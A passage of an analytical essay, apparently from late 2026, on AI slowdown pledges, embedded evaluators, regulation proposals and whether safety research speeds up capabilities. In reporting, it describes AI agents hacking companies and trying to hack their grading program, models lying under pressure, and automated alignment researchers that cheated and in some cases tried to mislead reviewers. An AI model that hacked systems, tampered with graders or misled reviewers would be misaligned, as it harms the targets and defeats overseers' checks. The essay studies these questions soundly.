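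This incentive protects best against failures that people can see and trace to a company, and much less against a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction.

Other developers had incidents too. According to KTVU's timeline, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations. Staff discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a test by the security firm Irregular, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

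Google went on to release four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news story reposted on Freedom Bunker, a weak source. If the count is right, an incident alone doesn't make a developer stop releasing models. But the comparison is imperfect, because Amodei considers other companies' incidents less severe than OpenAI's.

### An offer to let inspectors in

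On 12 September Amodei called for a common policy in response to the alarm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

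Amodei thinks that earlier calls for a pause, such as those of 2023, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He argues that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave alignment researchers even an extra year or two.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-level access. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support to be legal. Finally, democratic governments would seek an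 agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so in an assurance game the evaluators would provide the evidence rivals need before slowing down themselves.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Altman also said OpenAI would let independent evaluators in, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. There was support for a slowdown inside OpenAI before the essay. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards.

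Altman's pledge is the best evidence from 2026 for the assurance game, because one developer made a commitment and its closest rival promised to match it. But Altman promised to match the inspections, which do not slow anyone down by themselves. According to the summary of The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), it was unclear how far companies would go in imposing new limits.

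Google's position was similarly mixed. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said that slowing frontier releases was worth considering, but that the industry still had to discuss how to do it. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网, 2026) relayed his remarks from the *Financial Times*, along with a complaint by DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. They were worried that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning shows less openly than before what the model is doing, and argued that competition may weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable. Their complaint supports the premise about competition, although it concerns a rival's product. Google's James Manyika said that the only race his company wanted to join was the race to get the technology right.

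On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported that month. Musk and Meta's leaders accepted some outside scrutiny in principle. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The accord did not require any company to delay a model, and Meta released a new one in November.

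By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but developers still could not adequately verify each other's restraint. The assurance game's forecast of how they would respond to proof of restraint therefore remains untested.

### Anthropic's delay

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's September pause.

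Anthropic used the delay to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to copy a model. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, and the company said it would extend the delay if its safeguards were not good enough by January, Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

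Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could use up almost half of a three-month lead. Delay can also cost a developer money. According to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, companies recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.

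Anthropic still released most of its products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The blogger at Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a delay they cannot verify, even if it is real.

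Anthropic is also trying out a waiting rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement, and to give people time to study a new model first. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, each version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next, and Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

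Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability, much longer than the voluntary 14-day wait. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were released 48 days apart. The voluntary wait is less than a third of that interval, and even the shortest wait he proposes would exceed it. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because a wait would start when training ends and apply only to certain models, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Tech Trenches points out another weakness in the voluntary version, which is that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

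OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays show that developers sometimes hold back unilaterally despite competition. The delays are consistent with a weaker version of the premise, that competition limits how long a developer will wait and how much it will give up. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can observe how careful the same companies would have been without rivals.

### A law or an agreement between companies

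Later on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, which would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The plan relies on shared standards among developers, whereas Amodei wants a law, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains.

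| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Congress, with states free to go further in most areas | Developers, through common standards |
| What a developer must do | Assess risks before training, internal use and release; meet standards that fit the model's capability; wait before using a much better model to improve its successor | Show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold |
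| Who checks | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | Left open |
| What happens after a violation | Authorities can block training, internal use or release | Left open |

Amodei's version includes inspections and penalties, both of which developers would need in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's version could work only in an assurance game, and even then developers would need reliable evidence about one another.

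OpenAI has offered some evidence by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

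Companies also need to know how careful their rivals are, because a company that learns only how close its rivals are in capability may become less careful itself. OpenAI's proposal covers care too, since passing the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Without an agreed test of that, however, companies could learn from the published figures how close the race is, but not whether anyone is being careful.

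### Restraint and self-interest

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record 81 billion dollars, and the essay came out eleven days later. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in the risk section of its 26 October prospectus. In the blogger's view, Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a possible cost and to everyone else as leadership on safety.

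The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the blogger does not attribute the rise to the essay. He believes the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The listing may therefore help explain when and how Anthropic publicised the delay, but it explains the delay itself less well.

Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that protect established companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar complaint after the November essay. He said that leading companies, which can afford large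 legal teams, would write the rules and keep newcomers out, and that Amodei had not explained who would oversee the regulators.

Some details of the proposal count against this suspicion. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through negligence even if they comply with the rules. A company trying to protect itself would more naturally ask for one mild federal law that overrides the states and limits lawsuits. His rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt small startups but not a newcomer about to catch up. But if every leading developer had to wait equally long, they would tend to keep their current positions, which would benefit whichever company was ahead.

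Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Sincerity does not settle whether they are right to build frontier models. Albergotti reports the other side of the debate from the commentator Liron Shapira, who said that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but that their work makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

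Zvi also takes the concern seriously but criticises the standard. He thinks Amodei must assume that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's "race to the top". Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers the company's idea of good practice "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. If Zvi is right about the standard, a developer could resist competitive pressure better than its rivals and still be too careless.

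### Washington and Beijing

In September, Trump rejected an AI slowdown. Axios reported that month, in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, that he considered a strong, smart president enough protection. Congress may be more willing to act after January, when Democrats take control of both houses, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coldly even if they pass a bill. Companies that say they need a law to slow down together may therefore have to wait for one.

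Alberto reports that China's state-run *Global Times* described the September essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and exclude China from global governance. The first complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to keep the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips, even as it coordinates with China on safety. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chinese leaders might rather race than accept an arrangement designed to keep them behind.

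Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so how much restraint his position allows depends partly on the size of the American lead. He puts the lead at six to twelve months at most, so a single delay of six weeks would leave most of it intact. But if a developer trained two models a year and the law required a wait of 60 to 90 days for each, the waits would total four to six months a year. The developer would lose less time than that because other research would continue, but repeated waits could still threaten a six-month lead if China had no similar rule.

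Zvi thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

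## When safety research speeds up scaling

Safety researchers also affect the pace of AI development, whatever governments and companies agree to. A method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable or easier to sell. The case for building outside the race relies on this effect in its second premise, that safety researchers who work with frontier developers speed them up.

A capability externality is a speed-up in general AI progress that safety research causes as a side effect. Economists use "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision. The speed-up can be technical, as when alignment researchers stumble on a more efficient way to train models, a possibility Hobbhahn and Räuker raise in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It can also be commercial, when a better-behaved product attracts customers and investors. Merely showing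 that something is possible can prompt rivals to try it.

In capabilities research, by contrast, speeding up scaling is the goal. Misuse of published results is a separate problem because it can do harm without making any model more capable. For example, a criminal might read a paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and use one to get instructions for a weapon.

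### The argument for restraint

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a blog post by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues for restraint. It addresses people who see more than a 10 per cent chance that unaligned AGI will lead to catastrophe. For them, time before dangerous systems arrive is valuable because alignment researchers need it. Some safety work shortens that time by advancing capabilities, and the loss can outweigh the gain. Conjecture accepts that such work may sometimes be necessary, but compares it to stealing, which most people would excuse only on very strong evidence, not on a merely plausible argument.

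Conjecture sets the bar so high for two reasons. Investors, journals and colleagues reward advances in capability much more than advances in alignment, so researchers have an incentive to find arguments for advancing capabilities. One group can also speed up AI without anyone else's consent. If ten groups each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish a risky result, the chance that at least one published it would be 65 per cent.

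A useful project can do more harm than good. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 60 more months of work, and dangerous systems will arrive in 48 months. A project saves 3 months of safety work but also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, by 1 month if nobody copies its methods and by 4 months if rivals do.

| | Safety work needed (months) | Time left (months) | Shortfall (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
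| No project | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Project, not copied | 57 | 47 | 10 |
| Project, copied by rivals | 57 | 44 | 13 |

The project helps if it saves more months of safety work than it loses. Nobody knows the real figures behind the estimates of 60 and 48 months, but they don't affect this comparison. They matter only if there is time to spare, because losing a month may then do no harm.

If the risk rises in proportion to the shortfall, a researcher who is unsure about copying can use the expected shortfall. With a probability p of copying, this is 10 + 3p months, so the project is worthwhile if p is below two-thirds.

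The example also assumes that every month of safety work is equally productive. If researchers could do twice as much in the last months before the danger, losing one of those months would be equivalent to losing two ordinary ones. The project would then reduce the shortfall by only 1 month if nobody copied it, and increase it by 5 if rivals did. The example further assumes that nobody else would have done the same work, which is the assumption people dispute most in real cases.

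### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of alignment training. A separate network learns to predict which answers human raters prefer, and its predictions supply the reward for training the main model. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop the method, which the company later used to train ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano led some of the research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), about two months after ChatGPT came out. He thinks researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need much of the same machinery as RLHF.

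Christiano considers the harm small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway. He also thought holding it back would have created an overhang. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

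He expects the side effects of safety research in general to be small because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up. Hobbhahn and Räuker's rough count of papers from 2021 supports the first reason. They found 533 on safety, against 35,000 to 47,000 on AI and machine learning as a whole, or between 1.1 and 1.5 per cent. If safety researchers contributed 1 per cent of AI progress over four years, they would bring the danger nearer by about half a month. But Hobbhahn and Räuker warn that safety researchers may contribute more than their share because they focus especially on the most powerful systems. If they contributed ten times their share, they would bring the danger nearer by almost five months.

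A critic argued in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. The critic estimated that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as about 10 billion dollars of extra investment would have, partly by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this implausible until he learned that the critic put total AI investment at 200 to 500 billion dollars. He then accepted that the effect was equivalent to a 2 to 5 per cent increase in investment, which he thought might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

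The critic believed that this money would hasten AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. These figures are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. But even ten weeks would be worth losing if RLHF saved three months of safety work, as the project in the example did. The time RLHF saved is at least as hard to estimate as how much it hastened AGI.

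It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, the ease of access and the improvement in language models since GPT-3. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which seemed to have failed commercially because it lacked RLHF. But the claim that Sydney lacked RLHF was an outsider's guess. Other commenters compared two OpenAI models, one trained on examples and one with RLHF, but the models might also have learned from different data.

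The shortfall example leaves out one possible harm. If ChatGPT intensified the race, it may have made developers less careful as well as faster, and counting lost weeks would not measure that. This harm would weigh against RLHF only to the extent that ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF.

### "Others would have done it anyway"

If commercial developers were about to invent RLHF, safety researchers did little to change the pace of scaling by inventing it first. Conjecture replies that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure, so ideas could go unused for years. It adds that a method that seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others. For example, it says that a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, a few years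 before it became widely known. This may show that good ideas spread slowly, but earlier models may also have been too weak to benefit much from the technique.

Conjecture also argues that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher makes the same excuse. They do, but so do the benefits. Twenty projects that each save three weeks of safety work and speed up scaling by one week are better than one such project, unless their benefits overlap more than their accelerations do.

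Its other argument is that a small advance made early has large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential. But on a simple exponential curve, an advance brings the danger forward by the same amount of time whether it comes early or late. If capability doubles every 12 months, a discovery that makes models 10 per cent more capable brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks (12 × log₂ 1.1 ≈ 1.65 months). An early advance matters more only if it also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting investment. ChatGPT's effect on investors may therefore have mattered more than any technical contribution from RLHF.

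The defence is also weaker than it seems, because if others would soon have made the same discovery, they would soon have produced its safety benefits too. One commenter concluded that RLHF research must then have had no net effect. Someone in the thread replied that doing things sooner still matters, as it does in most of science.

A project's net effect depends on how much of its safety work and how much of its speed-up would have happened without it. Suppose rivals copy the project in the example, but three-quarters of both would have happened anyway. The project then saves 0.75 months of safety work and speeds up scaling by 1 month, so it still does slight harm. If others would have produced three-quarters of the speed-up but none of the safety work, the project saves 3 months and speeds up scaling by 1. The defence therefore works best for methods that companies want for commercial reasons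 but would not study for safety. RLHF might be such a method, but only if safety researchers learned things from it that product teams would have missed.

### Published interpretability findings

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Those working on safety hope to detect goals that a model's good behaviour conceals. But engineers can use the same knowledge to design better networks.

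In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Stanford researchers were then developing H3, a network layer intended to replace most of a transformer's attention, the mechanism that lets it compare tokens across a text. They used a task based on induction heads to identify what earlier alternatives to attention could not do, and designed H3 to do it.

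This case shows how a capability externality can arise, but not that it was large. The Stanford group also used a memory task from older research unrelated to safety, so they might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's work. Frontier developers still use transformers. It would be just as hard to show how much the work on induction heads has improved safety, so nobody can say whether it has done more for safety or for capabilities.

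### Benchmarks that reward capability

Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. If more capable models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and tests how many benchmarks allow it.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as a single capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the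 two measures put the models in the same order, and −100 per cent means the order is reversed. They repeated the test using the computing power used in training instead of the capability score.

In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman systems) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
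| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
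| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested were closely correlated with capability, so developers can raise scores on those simply by scaling. Scaling also makes models more sycophantic and increases their dangerous knowledge.

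A high correlation between benchmark scores and general capability suggests that scaling would have raised the scores anyway, so a safety researcher's contribution may be redundant. It also makes it more likely that whatever raises the score is an ordinary improvement in capability. It does not show that research on the topic speeds up AI, because the correlations compare finished models, not research projects. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

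The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. The Brier score is a common measure of this, and lower is better. For a model that always claims the same confidence c and is right with probability a, the score is (a − c)² + a(1 − a). Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and claims 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and claims 80 per cent confidence scores 0.10, a better score despite worse calibration. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. The correlation fell to 20.1 per cent when they measured calibration error alone.

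Later studies support the distinction between what models know and how they tend to behave. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models under pressure to say something false, then asked them neutral questions to find out what they treated as true. It counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answers. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3 per cent) but negatively with honesty (−59.9 per cent). Several of the same people worked on *Safetywashing*, so the two studies are not independent.

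*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models behave unsafely as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed how much such correlations depend on the way safety is measured. It examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Scores that averaged success on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.16 when the score counted only safe records that models correctly recognised.

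That second correlation fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty, which shows that small samples can mislead. A program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on R-Judge's official score, so a high score may reflect neither safety nor capability. The models tested came out in 2024 and 2025, and the results may differ for the more agentic systems of late 2026.

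### Rules for researchers

One proposed rule is to keep risky results private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, made nondisclosure its default because its results might speed up AI, as Hobbhahn and Räuker report. Secrecy stops rivals from copying a method, but also stops other safety researchers from using or checking it. Suppose secrecy prevents copying in the shortfall example but halves the benefit, so that the project saves 1.5 months and loses 1. The shortfall is then 11.5 months, so secrecy is better than publication only if the chance of rivals copying a published method is above one-half.

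Secrecy can also fail because results leak, and news that something is possible may be enough to help a rival. The research group EleutherAI claimed that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper. A frontier developer that keeps its safety results private can still use them to build stronger models. Independent researchers can withhold a result from every developer, but publishing it may help them all.

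Differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. For AI safety, researchers would look for methods that improve safety more than capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend improving the balance between the two and offer a worksheet for researchers to assess how their own papers affect extreme risks. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to come with its correlation with capability, and advise researchers to work on problems that scaling won't solve.

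A stricter version is to rank topics by the ratio of their safety gain to their capability gain. This avoids the worst projects but does not always pick the best one. A project that saves 3 months of safety work and speeds up capabilities by 1 month has a ratio of 3. Another that saves 6 months and speeds up capabilities by 3 has a ratio of only 2, but it reduces the shortfall by 3 months instead of 2. A researcher who has time for only one should choose the second if the estimates are reliable. The ratio is a better guide when the capability gains might be far larger than estimated. If both projects sped up capabilities by twice as much as expected, the first would still reduce the shortfall by a month, and the second would not reduce it at all.

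These rules can conflict with lowering the alignment tax, because a method that makes a safer system more useful may reduce risk even though it also advances capabilities. Hobbhahn and Räuker therefore doubt that avoiding all acceleration is clearly the best policy while other developers keep advancing.

Companies face the same problem of definition when they write their own rules, such as the exemption for safety research in Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule. Correlations between benchmarks cannot settle which projects deserve the exemption, because the same project may improve both safety and capability. Outside evaluators could ask Anthropic to estimate both effects before it grants an exemption, then compare those estimates with the actual effects.

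## Whether safety research needs frontier systems

The access argument for working at the frontier is that speeding up AI a little may be justified if safety researchers can learn what they need only from the most capable models. The overhang argument is that progress now uses up capacity that could otherwise allow a sudden jump later. The influence argument is that a careful company near the front improves how its rivals behave. Access is a reason to study frontier models, overhang is a reason to advance them, and influence is a reason to run a company that sells them.

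### Failures that only capable models show

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives access to frontier models as a major reason the company exists. It argues that the most serious failures might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods and failures change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work on those models can produce convincing evidence of it.

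Anthropic accepted that small models could in principle be enough for safety research but did not believe they were. It also acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the development of dangerous technology. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

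Amodei has since likened studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, access to frontier models in 2023 helped less with understanding dangerous agents than Anthropic suggested at the time, though it still helped the company develop training methods. His description of current models also implies that researchers now have plenty to study without more capable ones, and he does want to slow down.

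The attack on Hugging Face revealed behaviour that weaker models could not have shown. Amodei describes OpenAI's agents as acting as a fanatically devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the program that graded them. Researchers could not have observed a model breaking into another company until one was capable of it. But OpenAI learned this by accident, and its work at the frontier created the danger as well as the knowledge. Researchers who now know what to look for may be able to reproduce parts of the behaviour in weaker models.

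A planned experiment supports the access argument more directly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model helps train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who must supervise systems more intelligent than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Working with two small open models, human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97.

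When Anthropic tried Claude's best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Someone who had worked only with the small models might have thought the problem nearly solved. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so the model's size may not explain the failure.

One opponent of a pause in AI development takes the access argument further, arguing that theoretical work on alignment achieved very little before capable models existed and that a pause would return the field to plausible but false speculation. But a pause on new models would leave the existing ones available. If those are as instructive as Amodei says, researchers could keep experimenting on them for some time.

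### Studying frontier models from outside

Safety researchers do not have to build frontier models if another developer gives them access. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has given selected outside researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it went on sale. Customers can test how a released model behaves, but they usually cannot see what happens inside it or how the company trained it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers can examine its internals and retrain it, but these models tend to be less capable than frontier models.

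How much that lag matters depends on how long a failure is visible in frontier models before it could cause a catastrophe. Researchers whose models are six months behind have 18 months to study a failure that is visible for two years, but no time if it is visible for only six months. If Amodei was right in September that a catastrophic swarm could be 6 to 12 months away, a six-month lag left outsiders at most six months and perhaps none.

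Embedded evaluators would have the inside view that other outsiders lack, but they might have little time for their own research. Anthropic also justifies being inside by arguing that a safety organisation needs the practical knowledge to put new research into real systems quickly. Better access for outsiders would not remove this reason, since an outsider who finds a remedy still has to persuade a developer to use it.

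### Claude as an alignment researcher

Researchers may want access to capable models as research assistants as well as subjects of study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to correct ten alignment failures in small open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks.

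For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The automated researcher then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The five could read and build on one another's results.

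The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40 to 70 per cent on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and took the geometric mean of the gap closed on each, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another would score 40 per cent, not 50, and a method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

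Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed one. The comparison favours Claude because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude's figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. On deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20 per cent. But Anthropic also says that Claude's best method on deception was 20 per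 cent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference.

The main experiment needed a capable model to do the research, but the model being studied did not have to be capable. Each automated researcher cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, so five would cost about 960 dollars for 48 hours, plus the computing power for training. Independent researchers could afford that, and the code is public. The experiment therefore gives a good reason to let outsiders use capable models, but a weaker reason to join a company that builds them. It also does not show how capable the model doing the research had to be, because all the main results came from Opus 4.8.

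Another test did need inside access. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, and the winning solution used only about 2,400 examples. This is an early sign that developers could use each model to align a stronger successor, as they hope to do. However, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 65 per cent figure also comes from the automated audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere.

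The experiment provides little evidence about failures that nobody can measure. Claude always had a score to improve, but no score exists for a failure that researchers have not discovered, or for a model that hides its goals well enough to pass every test. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because researchers get feedback on capability more easily. In that case, better automated researchers could speed up both kinds of work and still leave safety further behind.

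Chen and colleagues found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported depended on cheating. They warn that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or choose only its best runs, and that people would find this harder to notice in research with no agreed measure of success.

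### Whether progress now slows progress later

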